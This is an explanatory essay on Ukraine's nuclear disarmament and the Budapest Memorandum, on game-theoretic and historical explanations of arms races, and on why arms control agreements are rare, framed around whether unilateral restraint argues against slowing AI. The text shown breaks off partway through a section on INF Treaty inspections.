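# Nuclear arms races and unilateral restraint: Ukraine's disarmament and what it implies for slowing AI

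## What is the problem of restraint, and how does Ukraine illustrate it?

Ukraine became independent in 1991 with the world's third-largest nuclear arsenal on its territory, left there by the Soviet Union. Between 1992 and 1996, Ukraine sent all the warheads to Russia. In 1994, Russia, the United States and the United Kingdom signed the Budapest Memorandum, promising to respect Ukraine's borders and not to use force against it. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and launched a full-scale invasion in 2022.

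Most of the dates below come from a chronology, the Arms Control Association's *Ukraine, Nuclear Weapons, and Security Assurances at a Glance*.

- 16 July 1990: Ukraine, still a Soviet republic, declares its sovereignty and pledges not to accept, produce or acquire nuclear weapons.
- 31 July 1991: The United States and the Soviet Union sign START I, a treaty to cut their long-range nuclear forces.
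- 26 December 1991: The Soviet Union dissolves. Its nuclear weapons are now in four countries: Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan.
- 30 December 1991: Leaders of the new states agree in Minsk to keep the weapons under joint command and to dismantle those in Ukraine by the end of 1994.
- 23 May 1992: In the Lisbon Protocol, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan commit themselves to joining the 1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) as states without such weapons.
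- Mid-1992: The last of the shorter-range weapons leave Ukraine for Russia.
- 14 January 1994: The presidents of Ukraine, Russia and the United States sign the Trilateral Statement, which sets the terms for removing the rest.
- 5 December 1994: Ukraine joins the NPT, and the four governments sign the Budapest Memorandum.
- 1 June 1996: The last warhead leaves Ukraine.
- 30 October 2001: Ukraine eliminates the last of the missiles and bombers that had carried the warheads.
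- 18 March 2014: Russia annexes Crimea, and it backs separatists in the east of the country.
- 24 February 2022: Russia invades Ukraine on a large scale.

The war was still going on in December 2026. Fenbert (2026), in *Officials from Europe, Ukraine, US meet to align positions ahead of peace*, reported that the three sides had met to prepare for talks with Russia. Bill Clinton, who had signed the memorandum as US president, wrote on its 32nd anniversary, 5 December, that Ukraine had met its obligations and had every right to expect the other signatories to honour theirs (The New Voice of Ukraine, *Ukraine kept its word*, 2026).

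### Holding back, alone or together

The problem of restraint is that rivals may all gain if they all hold back, yet any one of them may lose by doing so alone. If two hostile neighbours each build a hundred missiles, both have paid for them and neither is safer than before. If both had stopped at ten, they would have saved a good deal of money, and an accident or a panic could do less damage. But a government that stops at ten while its neighbour goes on to a hundred makes itself the weaker party, and it cannot count on having time to catch up.

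Unilateral restraint means that one party limits itself without a binding promise that its rivals will do the same. Under reciprocal restraint, each party limits itself on condition that the others do too. Some cases are hard to classify as one or the other. On 27 September 1991, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw most of its short-range nuclear weapons from their sites in Europe and destroy many of them, although no treaty required this. Eight days later the Soviet president, Mikhail Gorbachev, announced similar steps.

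That looks like unilateral restraint becoming reciprocal in just over a week, though Moscow had its own reasons. *Non-Proliferation and State Succession* (Budjeryn, 2022), a history drawn from archives and interviews, cites a former Soviet commander who said the military had been secretly moving such weapons back to Russia since the late 1980s. Neither side inspected the other, and a former US arms negotiator says in Just Security's *Ukraine's Ironclad Security Is Inseparable from Peace* that it has never been clear what Russia actually did.

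Critics of pacing, the deliberate slowing of growth in AI capability, argue that a company or country that slows down alone will be overtaken by its rivals, and they cite Ukraine as a warning. Whether Ukraine supports their argument is an open question. The answer depends largely on what Ukraine gave up, whether keeping it would have helped, and whether an AI developer that slows down becomes vulnerable in a similar way.

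The short version of the story also conflates three things: rivals reducing their weapons together, one state renouncing its own, and outsiders promising to protect it. People probably confuse them partly because all three were formalized in Budapest on 5 December 1994. That day, the parties to START I exchanged the documents that brought the treaty into force, Ukraine submitted its accession to the NPT, and the three nuclear powers signed the memorandum.

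Yet each can happen without the others. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to cut their forces but each kept thousands of warheads. South Africa gave up its bombs in the early 1990s, and no rival gave up anything in exchange. Japan has an American promise of military protection, though it never had nuclear weapons to trade for it.

### Reduction between rivals

Arms control means agreed limits on weapons, covering their number, type, location and inspection. It usually leaves the weapons in existence, whereas disarmament eliminates them, or at least a whole class of them. START I was an ambitious arms control treaty. Steven Pifer, who worked on the region at the US State Department in the 1990s, writes in *The Trilateral Process* (2011) that it was the first agreement to reduce strategic offensive arms rather than just cap them. In 1990 each superpower deployed more than 10,000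 strategic warheads on more than 2,200 missiles and bombers. The treaty allowed each of them 6,000 warheads and 1,600 missile launchers and bombers.

"Strategic" weapons are long-range weapons that can reach the other side's homeland, such as intercontinental missiles, submarine-launched missiles and heavy bombers. "Tactical" weapons have shorter ranges and usually smaller yields, and were meant for the battlefield. Budjeryn notes that the term "tactical" has fallen into disrepute, since using even a small nuclear weapon would have strategic consequences, but she keeps it because the politicians of the time used it. The tactical weapons had left Ukraine by mid-1992, after one interruption to their withdrawal that spring, and the long argument that followed was about the strategic ones.

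The treaty has one set of numbers for warheads, the parts that explode, and another for delivery systems, the missiles and aircraft that carry them. One missile may carry several warheads. Kazakhstan had 104 SS-18s, the largest Soviet missile, each with ten warheads, for a total of 1,040, whereas each of the 81 missiles in Belarus carried one.

Pifer describes how Moscow treated ownership of the warheads and their delivery systems differently. It insisted that the warheads were not Ukraine's and had to go to Russia, but came to accept that the missiles and bombers were in practice Ukrainian, on the understanding that Ukraine would give them up too. This also spared Russia the cost of eliminating them. The distinction explains why some accounts date the end of Ukraine's disarmament to 1996, when it finished giving up the warheads, and others to 2001, when it finished with the delivery systems.

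Ukraine took on START I obligations as one of the Soviet Union's successors, but the treaty was a bargain between Washington and Moscow, and Ukraine had not been in an arms race with either. The strategic missiles on its soil had been aimed at the United States, but Budjeryn writes that nobody in Washington in December 1991 seriously feared that Ukraine would threaten the American homeland. American officials wanted the weapons gone mainly because of the NPT.

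### Renunciation and the NPT

States have very rarely chosen denuclearisation, the removal of all nuclear weapons from their territory. Budjeryn counts four that have. South Africa dismantled weapons it had built itself. The other three, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine, had some of the roughly 29,000 weapons that the Soviet Union left behind, more than two thirds of which were in Russia. Unlike most nuclear states, these three had weapons on their territory before they became independent, and decided only afterwards what to do with them.

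A country can also have a weapon on its soil without having operational control, the practical ability to target and launch it. *Ukraine*, a profile by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, states that Ukraine never had operational control.

Budjeryn warns against treating the post-Soviet cases as one. Belarus agreed to disarm without being pushed, and Kazakhstan agreed after a short hesitation. In Ukraine, some leading politicians argued that their country had as much right to the Soviet inheritance as Russia did and should bargain accordingly. All three countries eventually gave up the weapons. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Lisbon Protocol At a Glance*, the last strategic weapons left Kazakhstan in April 1995, Ukraine in June 1996 and Belarus in November 1996.

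The treaty they joined deliberately treats its members unequally. UNODA's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)* defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that built and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, which covers the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), the United Kingdom, France and China. These five agree not to give nuclear weapons to anyone or help any other state acquire them. Every other member agrees not to make or receive them, and accepts verification by the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose safeguards are meant to detect any diversion of civilian nuclear material to weapons.

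In return, the members without weapons keep the right to nuclear energy and get a promise of technical co-operation. They also get a commitment from all members, including the five, to negotiate in good faith towards ending the nuclear arms race and towards disarmament. The treaty sets no deadline for those negotiations to produce results. Any member may leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its "supreme interests".

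The Non-Proliferation Treaty's 1967 cut-off meant that no new country could join as a nuclear-weapon state. The former negotiator writing in Just Security recalls making this point in a State Department memorandum in April 1992, which said the drafters intended there never to be more than five such states. If Ukraine had kept nuclear weapons, it would have had to stay outside the treaty, alongside India, Pakistan and Israel.

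The timing made Washington more anxious, because the NPT's members were due to decide in 1995 whether to extend the treaty. They extended it indefinitely. In 1993 Dmytro Pavlychko, who chaired the Ukrainian parliament's foreign relations committee, had dismissed the NPT as discriminatory towards Ukraine and likely to expire soon anyway. Even so, in *Inheriting the Bomb*, Budjeryn (2022) singles out the treaty among the reasons Ukraine disarmed, because it supplied a framework for managing the Soviet nuclear collapse.

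### Protection by others

States want nuclear weapons mostly for deterrence. Nuclear deterrence uses the threat of nuclear retaliation to make a potential attacker expect to lose more than it could gain. The threat is credible only if the attacker believes that some of the weapons would survive a first strike and that the defender could and would use them. How far Ukraine could have met those conditions is disputed, but Pifer reports that its officials thought having the weapons brought some security and wanted to know what would replace it.

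One possible replacement was a security guarantee, a commitment to help defend a state that is attacked. A speaker at Brookings (2014), a Washington think tank, explained that to an American "a guarantee means commitment of military force", and named NATO members, South Korea and Japan as the countries that have one. A security assurance is a weaker, political promise to respect or support a state, without a duty to defend it by force.

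Ukraine received a security assurance rather than a guarantee. *Budapest Memorandum Myths* (2024), from CISAC, Stanford University's centre for international security, says the American and British governments avoided the word "guarantees" because it implied a commitment to fight. It also says the US Senate would probably not have approved such a commitment.

The words "assurance" and "guarantee" are easy to mix up. The official text, the United Nations' *Memorandum on security assurances in connection with Ukraine's accession to the Treaty* (1994), uses "assurances" in its English title. The Russian and Ukrainian versions, which are equally valid, use the ordinary word for guarantees (*garantii* in Russian, *harantii* in Ukrainian). Historians writing in English often use "guarantee" for the same document. Belenkina and Zsámboki, in *Nuclear Disarmament and the Budapest Memorandum*, use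 "guarantee" in one paragraph and "assurances" in the next.

Russia's commitment also differed from those of the United States and the United Kingdom, which were third parties. Russia was the neighbour that many Ukrainians feared, so it was promising not to attack, which is different from an outsider's promise to help.

Belarus and Kazakhstan received the same assurances in separate memoranda on the same day. Hoffman, in *Assurances Are Not Guarantees*, points out that discussions of Budapest nearly always omit both countries. He calls the episode the largest voluntary denuclearisation in history, and argues that the memorandum's collapse should end the use of assurances to persuade states to forgo nuclear weapons. The National Security Archive's *The Budapest Memorandum 1994 After 30 Years* (2024), which accompanied a release of declassified US documents, describes the same agreement as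 a non-proliferation success. The Archive is judging the removal of the warheads, while Hoffman is judging the security assurances, so the two disagree less than it appears.

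## Why do rivals keep arming when all would be safer with less?

Two neighbours with a hundred missiles each would both have been better off stopping at ten, and their governments may well know this. Political scientists have several explanations for why they keep building anyway, and these call for different remedies. Inspections and reassurance can help if both governments are merely afraid, but if one wants its neighbour's territory, reassurance may give it the opening it needs.

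### The prisoner's dilemma

Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Its best-known model of an arms race is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two states each decide whether to arm or show restraint without knowing what the other will do. The table gives illustrative payoffs for one state in this game and in another, the stag hunt. Higher numbers are better.

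| Outcome for the state | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt |
|---|---|---|
| It arms, the rival restrains itself | 5 | 3 |
| Both restrain themselves | 3 | 4 |
| Both arm | 1 | 2 |
| It restrains itself, the rival arms | 0 | 0 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, a state that arms gets a payoff of 5 instead of 3 if its rival restrains itself, and 1 instead of 0 if its rival arms. Arming is better in both cases, so both states arm and each gets 1, when each could have had 3 if both had shown restraint. Neither has made a mistake, given the choices it faced. Exchanging promises would not help, because each state would still do better by breaking its promise, whatever it expected the other to do.

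Officials reasoned this way long before game theory existed. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) quotes a 1903 British army memorandum about a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. If only Britain built one, it would gain a defensive advantage. If only Russia did, Russia would gain an offensive one. If both did, the advantages would cancel out, and Britain would have spent a good deal of money for no gain. W. G. Nicholson, who wrote the memorandum, concluded that building was the better choice on balance. Jervis points out that Nicholson never mentioned the possibility that neither side would build.

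### When the game repeats

Rivals set military budgets every year, so each can respond next year to what the other did this year. Suppose each state restrains itself until the other arms, and then arms forever. Suppose also that a payoff next year is worth only a fraction δ, called the discount factor, of the same payoff now. The discount factor is close to 1 for a patient government and close to 0 for one that cares very little about the future.

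Permanent restraint is worth 3 + 3δ + 3δ² and so on, which adds up to 3/(1 − δ). A state that cheats gets 5 once and then 1 in every later year, for a total of 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Restraint is at least as good as cheating when

3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by (1 − δ) gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, and therefore

δ ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5.

At a discount factor of 0.9, restraint is worth 30 and cheating 14. At 0.3, restraint is worth about 4.3 and cheating about 5.4, so the state cheats.

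All this assumes that the other side notices the cheating within the year. If it takes three years, the cheat collects the payoff of 5 three times before retaliation starts, and the condition becomes δ³ ≥ 0.5, so the discount factor must be at least 0.79. If it takes ten years, the factor must be at least 0.93. A government with a discount factor of 0.7 would keep an agreement if cheating were detected after one year but break it if detection took two, since 0.7² is 0.49, below the required 0.5. Verification, or checking that others keep an agreement, therefore has to be fast as well as accurate.

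Jervis recommends splitting a large bargain into a series of small ones, so that neither side can gain much from cheating once. The formula supports this advice. If arming alone brought a payoff of 4 instead of 5, a discount factor of one third would be enough to sustain restraint.

Repetition makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it. If each state expects the other to arm every year regardless, arming every year is still its best reply, and the two can stay stuck at 1 indefinitely. The threat of retaliation also works only if the victim survives to carry it out. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, gives the example of two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than have a gunfight, but who would each most like to shoot the other in the back. Expecting to share the town for a long time doesn't deter either of them, because the one who is shot can't retaliate.

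### The stag hunt

The stag hunt takes its name from a story by Rousseau. A group of hunters can catch a stag if they all stay at their posts, but any one of them may run off after a rabbit and spoil the hunt for the rest. In this game, each state likes joint restraint best, so if it were certain that its rival would hold back, it would too, for a payoff of 4 instead of the 3 it would get by arming.

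A state cannot be certain that its rival will restrain itself. Let p be the probability that the rival does. Restraint is then worth 4p on average, and arming is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or p + 2. Restraint is at least as good as arming only if 4p is at least p + 2, so p must be at least two thirds. A state that is 60 per cent confident in its rival's restraint will therefore arm, even if both states have the same preferences.

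Fearon thinks rivals could solve this by talking to each other. He finds it farfetched that two states would fail to reach the good outcome if coordination were really their only problem. Jervis is less hopeful, because a hunter in the stag hunt who voices doubts about the others gives them a reason to doubt him. The payoffs give Jervis some support. A state that has already decided to arm gets 3 instead of 2 if its rival holds back, so it has a reason to announce restraint anyway, which makes the announcement weak evidence of what it will do.

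Reducing the harm a state suffers when it restrains itself and its rival does not may do more good. If a state that restrained itself alone got 1 instead of 0, it would need to be only 50 per cent confident that its rival would show restraint too. Jervis considers the fear of being exploited the strongest force behind arms competition, and argues that a state able to survive being cheated can wait to see what its rival does. Americans disagreed about whether they could safely wait when they debated rushing the hydrogen bomb. Opponents of a crash programme thought the country would be safe even if the Soviet Union got ahead for a while, whereas supporters thought a Soviet lead would almost certainly bring catastrophe.

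A state in the stag hunt would rather have both sides hold back than be the only one armed, so it arms only out of fear. In the prisoner's dilemma, a state wants the advantage of being the only one armed and would arm even if it had nothing to fear. An outside observer can't tell from the missiles alone which game a state is in.

### The security dilemma

In a security dilemma, steps a state takes to protect itself make others less secure, so they respond in kind. Jervis contrasts this with ordinary life, where someone can put bars on their windows without alarming anyone except burglars. Before 1914, Britain needed a strong navy to keep its shipping lanes open. But a navy strong enough for that could also cut off Germany's trade and seize its colonies, whether or not Britain planned to. When Germany built a fleet, the British concluded that it could only be meant against them. Jervis thinks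 they were right, but that they overlooked how threatening their own fleet looked to Germany.

Jervis argues that the severity of the dilemma depends largely on whether attack or defence has the advantage, and on whether other states can tell weapons for attack from weapons for defence.

Attack has the advantage when it is easier to destroy the other side's army and take its land than to protect one's own. The effect on an arms race depends partly on the relative cost of attacking forces and defences. If a state can offset a dollar of its rival's attacking forces with fifty cents' worth of defences, each response is smaller than the purchase that provoked it, and the race dies down. If the state needs two dollars' worth, it will probably buy attacking forces too. Whether a state gains by moving first with its existing forces also matters, but it affects whether a crisis turns into a war more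 than how many weapons states buy.

Leaders' beliefs about whether attack or defense has the advantage can matter as much as the facts. Bismarck's short, decisive wars had persuaded European leaders that attack had the advantage, so in 1914 they hurried to strike first. The war soon showed that trenches and machine guns favored the defender. If the leaders had known this beforehand, Jervis writes, they would have rushed for their own trenches instead of the enemy's territory, and each side could have done so without threatening the other.

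If weapons for defence are useless for attack, a state can protect itself without frightening its neighbours. It also gets a warning when a neighbour starts to buy offensive weapons. Fortifications come close to this ideal because they cannot move. Most weapons are harder to classify. Anti-aircraft missiles seem purely defensive because they can only hit planes that come within range, but Egypt needed them to cover its advancing troops when it attacked Israel in 1973. Jervis combines the two conditions into four possible worlds.

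| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Forces for attack and defence look alike | The most dangerous world, with arms races and pressure to strike first. Europe before 1914 came close to it. | A milder dilemma, in which states can often find compatible policies. Most periods of history resemble it. |
| Forces for attack and defence look different | No dilemma, but aggression remains possible. Peaceful states get some warning. | The safest world. Peaceful states have no reason to buy weapons for attack. |

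There is no real defence against nuclear weapons, but Jervis argues that the result is much the same as if defence had the advantage. A state that can absorb a nuclear attack and still destroy the attacker has a second-strike capability, and both sides can have one at the same time. Missiles on submarines are especially reassuring, because they are hard to find and are not much use for destroying the other side's submarines. If both superpowers had relied on them, each could have built as many as it liked and the other would have had no military need to respond.

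Yet by 1990 the two superpowers' strategic arsenals were far larger than retaliation seemed to require. Jervis offers some possible reasons. Land-based missiles can destroy other land-based missiles, so each side had to keep count of the other's. Both wanted a wide margin of insurance. Some Americans also feared that allies would see a smaller arsenal as a sign of weaker resolve. Jervis thought Washington had partly created this belief and could partly undo it by arguing against it. These reasons explain some of the excess, but they make the arms race depend on politics and perceptions as well as on military danger.

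### Richardson's equations

Lewis Fry Richardson, an English physicist who had served in an ambulance unit in the First World War, took a different approach. He left out strategy altogether and described an arms race as a mechanical process, in which each side's weapons push up the other's. The standard form of his model, which *The impact of hostility on the stability of an arms race model* sets out before extending it, has two equations:

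dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

Here x and y are the two states' levels of arms, and dx/dt and dy/dt are the rates at which those levels change. The reaction coefficients k and l measure how strongly each state responds to the other's weapons. The fatigue coefficients a and b measure how much the burden of each state's own weapons slows its arming. The grievance terms g and h represent hostility that would make a state arm even against an unarmed neighbour, and a term is negative if the state feels goodwill.

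The race settles down if ab is greater than kl, that is, if fatigue outweighs reaction. To see why, suppose that the first state adds one unit of arms. The second will eventually add l/b units in response, and the first will then want kl/(ab) more units on account of that. If this number is less than one, each echo is weaker than the last, and the two states come to rest at

x = (bg + kh)/(ab − kl) and y = (ah + lg)/(ab − kl).

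If it is more than one, each round of reactions is larger than the last. Two states with grievances would then keep arming until something outside the equations, such as bankruptcy or war, stopped them.

Suppose two identical states each have a reaction of 0.5, a fatigue of 1 and a grievance of 10. The race is stable because 1 × 1 is greater than 0.5 × 0.5. Each state's arms level settles at (10 + 5)/(1 − 0.25) = 20.

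If one of them disarms completely and stays disarmed, the other's equation becomes dx/dt = −x + 10, and its arms fall from 20 to 10. Unilateral restraint removes the half of the rival's arms that was a response to its neighbour's weapons, but no amount of it will remove the half that came from grievance. The disarmed state now faces 10 with no arms of its own, whereas before both sides had 20.

The equations don't determine whether the state that disarmed is worse off. The two arsenals together have shrunk from 40 to 10, which should mean fewer accidents and less destruction in a war. But a rival with 10 may be deadly to a country with a long land border, even if it would be harmless to an island. Joint disarmament does not last either if the quarrel remains. Starting from zero, both states would rearm because of their grievances until each was back at 20. They would stay disarmed only if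 both grievances also fell to zero.

The model is limited because real governments look ahead, bluff and change their minds, and their reactions do not stay in fixed proportion for decades. Jervis nevertheless thinks it fits the years before 1914 well, when defence budgets responded sharply to increases on the other side. The model also helps distinguish the weapons a state has because its rival is armed from those it would want anyway, which people often confuse.

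### Why honest promises can fail

States become stronger or weaker over time, which creates a separate obstacle to agreement, the commitment problem, in which a deal fails because a party cannot bind itself to keep it once its power, interests or leaders change. The repeated prisoner's dilemma leaves this out because its players' strength never changes. Jervis stresses changes in leaders and aims, while Fearon shows that a deal can fail even if nobody's aims change and nobody is lying.

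He argues that because war is destructive, two rational states should always be able to find a settlement that both prefer to fighting. One of his explanations for why they sometimes fail is that the settlement may require a promise that a state will later have reason to break.

Suppose two states dispute territory that yields 100 a year. A war would permanently destroy a fifth of its value, and the winner would take the remaining 80. The rising state has a 30 per cent chance of winning a war this year and a 70 per cent chance from next year on. If the declining state fights now, it can expect 70 per cent of 80, or 56 a year. If it waits, the rising state could expect 56 a year from a war and will not settle for less, which leaves the declining state with 44 a year.

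The rising state could promise to take only 40 a year for ever, leaving 60 for the declining state, and both would prefer this deal to war. Forty is well above the 24 the rising state could expect from fighting now, and it may make the promise sincerely. But next year it will be able to get 56, and no court or police force can hold it to 40. Even giving up the whole 100 this year would not compensate a declining state that looks far enough ahead, so the declining state attacks before the rising state grows stronger.

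*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) shows that patient states will go to war if the change in the probability of winning, multiplied by the share of value that would survive a war, is greater than the share that a war would destroy. In the example, 0.4 × 0.8 is 0.32, which is more than the 0.2 destroyed. If the rising state's chances rose only to 50 per cent, the result would be 0.16, and the declining state would do better to accept 60 a year than to fight for 56. A large and rapid shift in power is therefore what makes promises unreliable. Powell finds the same mechanism behind surprise attacks, where a state that waits gives its rival the advantage of striking first.

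Patience gives a declining government more reason to fight, because it cares about all the bad years to come. Patience had the opposite effect in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where governments cooperated because they cared about losing future benefits.

Fearon sees some of this in 1914. German leaders feared Russia's growing military power, and Russia might have liked to avert a German attack by promising not to press its advantage in the Balkans. But once Russia was stronger, Austria would have had to give way there, and everyone knew Russia would be tempted to push. The promise was so plainly unenforceable that it was not worth proposing. Fearon does not think this problem caused the war by itself, but it made German leaders more willing to risk war.

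The problem is particularly awkward when states bargain over sources of power. In 1939 the Soviet Union demanded some small islands in the Gulf of Finland, which Stalin seems to have thought he needed to defend Leningrad. The Finns refused, largely because they expected him to use the islands to press for more, and the Soviet Union went to war. Weapons are also a source of power, so a state that gives them up in exchange for a promise is less able to make the other side keep that promise.

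Jervis's small bargains are only a partial answer, because they can keep the peace and still leave one party with less and less. Powell discusses a later model of Fearon's in which two states divide territory a little at a time, and each transfer makes the recipient slightly stronger. If every transfer changes the odds of winning a war only slightly, the states never fight. The weaker state keeps giving way because each demand leaves it no worse off than fighting would. War can break out when a single concession, such as a mountain pass, suddenly changes who would win.

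Staying armed is not always a stable alternative either. Powell points out that most models include the cost of war but not the cost of preventing it year after year. If deterrence is expensive enough, a state may prefer to fight once and be rid of the expense. President Eisenhower considered this argument in 1953, though the United States never acted on it. He wrote to his secretary of state that the cost of staying ahead of the Soviet Union indefinitely might drive the country to war or to some form of dictatorship, and that it might have to consider starting a war at the best available moment.

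### Ambition, prestige and politics at home

These models mostly treat a state as a single person with consistent aims. Sagan (1996), in *Why Do States Build Nuclear Weapons?*, argues that this leaves out too much, and compares three explanations of why states acquire the bomb. In the security model, states want protection against foreign threats. In the domestic politics model, nuclear weapons serve the interests of particular politicians, officials or organisations. In the norms model, having the bomb, or conspicuously refusing to have it, symbolises what kind of country a state is.

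The security model fits much of the history of nuclear proliferation. As Sagan summarizes its supporters' view, the Soviet Union responded to the American bomb, and Britain and France to the Soviet one. China armed after American nuclear threats in the 1950s, India after losing a war to China, and Pakistan out of fear of India. But Sagan also cites an estimate that about thirty countries could have built nuclear weapons at short notice, and most of them had not. He concludes that each model explains some cases quite well and others quite poorly.

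In *The Strategic Logic of Nuclear Proliferation*, Monteiro and Debs (2014) instead defend a security explanation that also accounts for much of the restraint. They find that only very powerful states, and weak states without a firm promise of protection, decide that the bomb is essential to their security. The debate continues, and Farago (2025) writes that Sagan's article made choosing a model significantly harder. Sagan's question is also narrower than the one about arms races, since a state might build its first bomb out of fear but build thousands more because its air force wanted more aircraft.

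Another objection is that some states arm to take something from others. Powell thinks that models based on uncertainty give a strange account of the 1930s, because they imply that Britain would have satisfied Hitler if it had known what he wanted. In fact, the more the British government learned about his aims, the surer it became that it could not accept them. Even Jervis, who did more than most to explain how frightened states provoke each other, argues that British leaders were so anxious not to repeat the mistakes of 1914 that they treated Germany, an aggressor, as an insecure state with limited grievances.

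### Telling the explanations apart

The size of an arsenal is poor evidence of a state's motive, since fear, greed and a powerful arms lobby can all produce a large one, but its composition is slightly better evidence. Jervis observes that France would not have needed tanks in the 1930s if Germany had had none, whereas Germany would have needed them to break through the French lines even if France had had none. A state that arms out of fear should therefore be willing to give up offensive weapons if its rival does too, while an aggressor should be unwilling. This test is imperfect because aggressors also build defences, as Hitler did on his western border, and may sign an agreement to gain time.

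Timing can help show whether a state arms for security or because of domestic politics. If it arms because its rival does, its purchases should follow the rival's and fall when the rival cuts back. In Richardson's terms, its reaction coefficient is well above zero. If its own arms makers and generals account for all 20 units, it will stay at 20 even after its rival has disarmed. Events that push both sides to arm at once can make this test misleading, since two arsenals can rise together without either causing the other to grow.

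India shows how hard it is to infer a state's motives from the date of its first nuclear test. It exploded its first device in May 1974, nearly ten years after China's first test. On the security account, India was responding to China and the research took that long. But Indira Gandhi's government was also in serious trouble at home that month, with a national railway strike under way, and a spectacular success helped it politically. Because the timing fits both explanations, records of what ministers and scientists said to each other before the decision would be better evidence.

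Secrecy counts against prestige as a motive, because hidden weapons impress nobody. South Africa built six nuclear weapons in the 1980s and kept them disassembled in a secret location. According to Sagan's summary of the security account, it planned to reveal them only if Soviet-backed forces threatened the country, hoping to shock the United States into helping. It halted the programme in 1989, as that threat was receding. This is good evidence that security was a motive for building the weapons, but weaker evidence that South Africa gave them up because the threat was receding. White minority rule was also ending, and the government may not have wanted to leave the bomb to its successors.

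## Why are nuclear arms agreements so rare?

Two rivals that both lose from an arms race could agree to stop it, whatever started it, but states have seldom done so. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) put the world's military spending in 2016 at $2.7 trillion, about 2.2 per cent of global output. They find arming even more puzzling than war, because war is fairly rare, while states everywhere have always armed.

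The United States and the Soviet Union, later Russia, tried repeatedly to limit their nuclear weapons. Their first attempt failed in 1946. The table lists five later agreements that took effect, all of which had ended by February 2026.

| Agreement | What it limited | Main means of checking | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| SALT I Interim Agreement, 1972 | Launchers for long-range missiles | Satellites | Ran out in 1977 |
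| ABM Treaty, 1972 | Defences against long-range missiles | Satellites | The United States withdrew in 2002 |
| INF Treaty, 1987 | Banned ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | Satellites and inspections | The United States withdrew in 2019 |
| START I, 1991 | 6,000 warheads on 1,600 missile launchers and bombers | Satellites, inspections and shared data | Ran out in 2009 |
| New START, 2010 | 1,550 deployed warheads on 700 deployed missiles and bombers | Satellites, inspections and shared data | Ran out in February 2026 |

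### The Baruch Plan

In 1946 the United States, then the only country with the bomb, offered to give it up on certain conditions. A board of consultants including the physicist Robert Oppenheimer had proposed an international Atomic Development Authority, with a worldwide monopoly on most of the work that could lead to a weapon. The authority would control the plants itself, so it would rely less on catching governments that misused their own.

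The consultants left enforcement out of the plan to avoid suggesting that Washington mistrusted Moscow, according to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*. Bernard Baruch, the adviser President Truman chose to present the plan to the United Nations, added it. He wanted "immediate and certain" punishment for violators that no member of the Security Council could veto.

The United States and the Soviet Union disagreed about who should give up what first. An Australian cable of the time, *Evatt to Chifley and Makin*, quotes Baruch's terms, under which the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only after a system of control was working and the punishments were in place. Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that states first ban nuclear weapons and then consider how to make sure everyone obeyed.

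Baruch's plan would have required the Soviet Union to open its territory and abandon its bomb project while the Americans still had bombs. Gromyko's would have required the Americans to destroy the only bombs in the world without being able to check whether Soviet scientists were building one. Washington also wanted the bomb to offset the Soviet army in Europe while American troops were going home.

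The Department of Energy describes the American and Soviet governments as showing no inclination to compromise. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* presents papers from Stalin's archive that show the Soviet position shifted slightly. In November 1946, the foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, asked to add international inspection to the Soviet proposal because the Americans were attacking it for having none. Stalin agreed. But the inspectors would have worked within the Security Council system, where Moscow had a veto.

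The UN commission backed Baruch's proposals in December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Soviet veto in the Security Council then blocked them. Putting the steps in a better order might not have helped. Stalin had started a crash programme to build the bomb in August 1945, and Gromyko wrote decades later that he was certain Stalin would not have given it up.

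### Limiting what satellites can see

In 1964 the United States proposed that both superpowers freeze their missile forces at existing levels, with inspectors to check. The Soviet Union refused inspections, and some American officials privately did not want Soviet inspectors either. Eight years later the two countries signed a similar agreement, SALT I, without inspections. Coe and Vaynman attribute the change to spy satellites, which by then were good enough for each side to watch the other.

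Negotiators call satellites and other remote sensors "national technical means", because each country operates its own. The United States and the Soviet Union each promised not to interfere with the other's sensors or hide the relevant weapons from them. But satellite images showed the number of silos and submarines much more reliably than the number of missiles, and they couldn't show how many warheads were inside a missile. SALT I therefore limited launchers. The Soviet Union could keep about 1,600 on land and the United States about 1,050. Washington accepted fewer partly because it was ahead in bombers and in fitting several warheads to one missile.

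The limits covered launchers but not warheads, so both countries kept putting more warheads on each missile, and the world's nuclear arsenal did not peak until 14 years later.

The ABM Treaty, signed on the same day, limited systems for shooting down incoming missiles. Such defences weaken a rival's second-strike capability, so the rival will want more missiles to get through them. The treaty allowed each side two defensive sites with 100 interceptors each, and a 1974 amendment cut this to one site. The sites needed large radars that took years to build, so satellites could spot a violation long before it mattered.

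The two governments did not need to want the same thing to reach an agreement. In *The Purposes of Arms Control*, Maurer (2018) argues that states have used such negotiations to pursue disarmament, stability and advantage over their rivals. He uses the ABM Treaty to show that the Nixon administration combined these aims.

### Inspectors at the factory gate

Satellites were much less useful for monitoring the missiles that the superpowers discussed in the 1980s. The Soviet SS-20 could reach targets across Europe from a mobile launcher, which could move at night and hide, so any ban would need inspectors on the ground.

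American negotiators at first demanded inspections "anytime, anywhere". The Soviet Union refused, and American officials then realised that they could not accept their own proposal, because Soviet inspectors would be allowed into American plants that worked on stealth aircraft and radar. The CIA even recommended no inspections.

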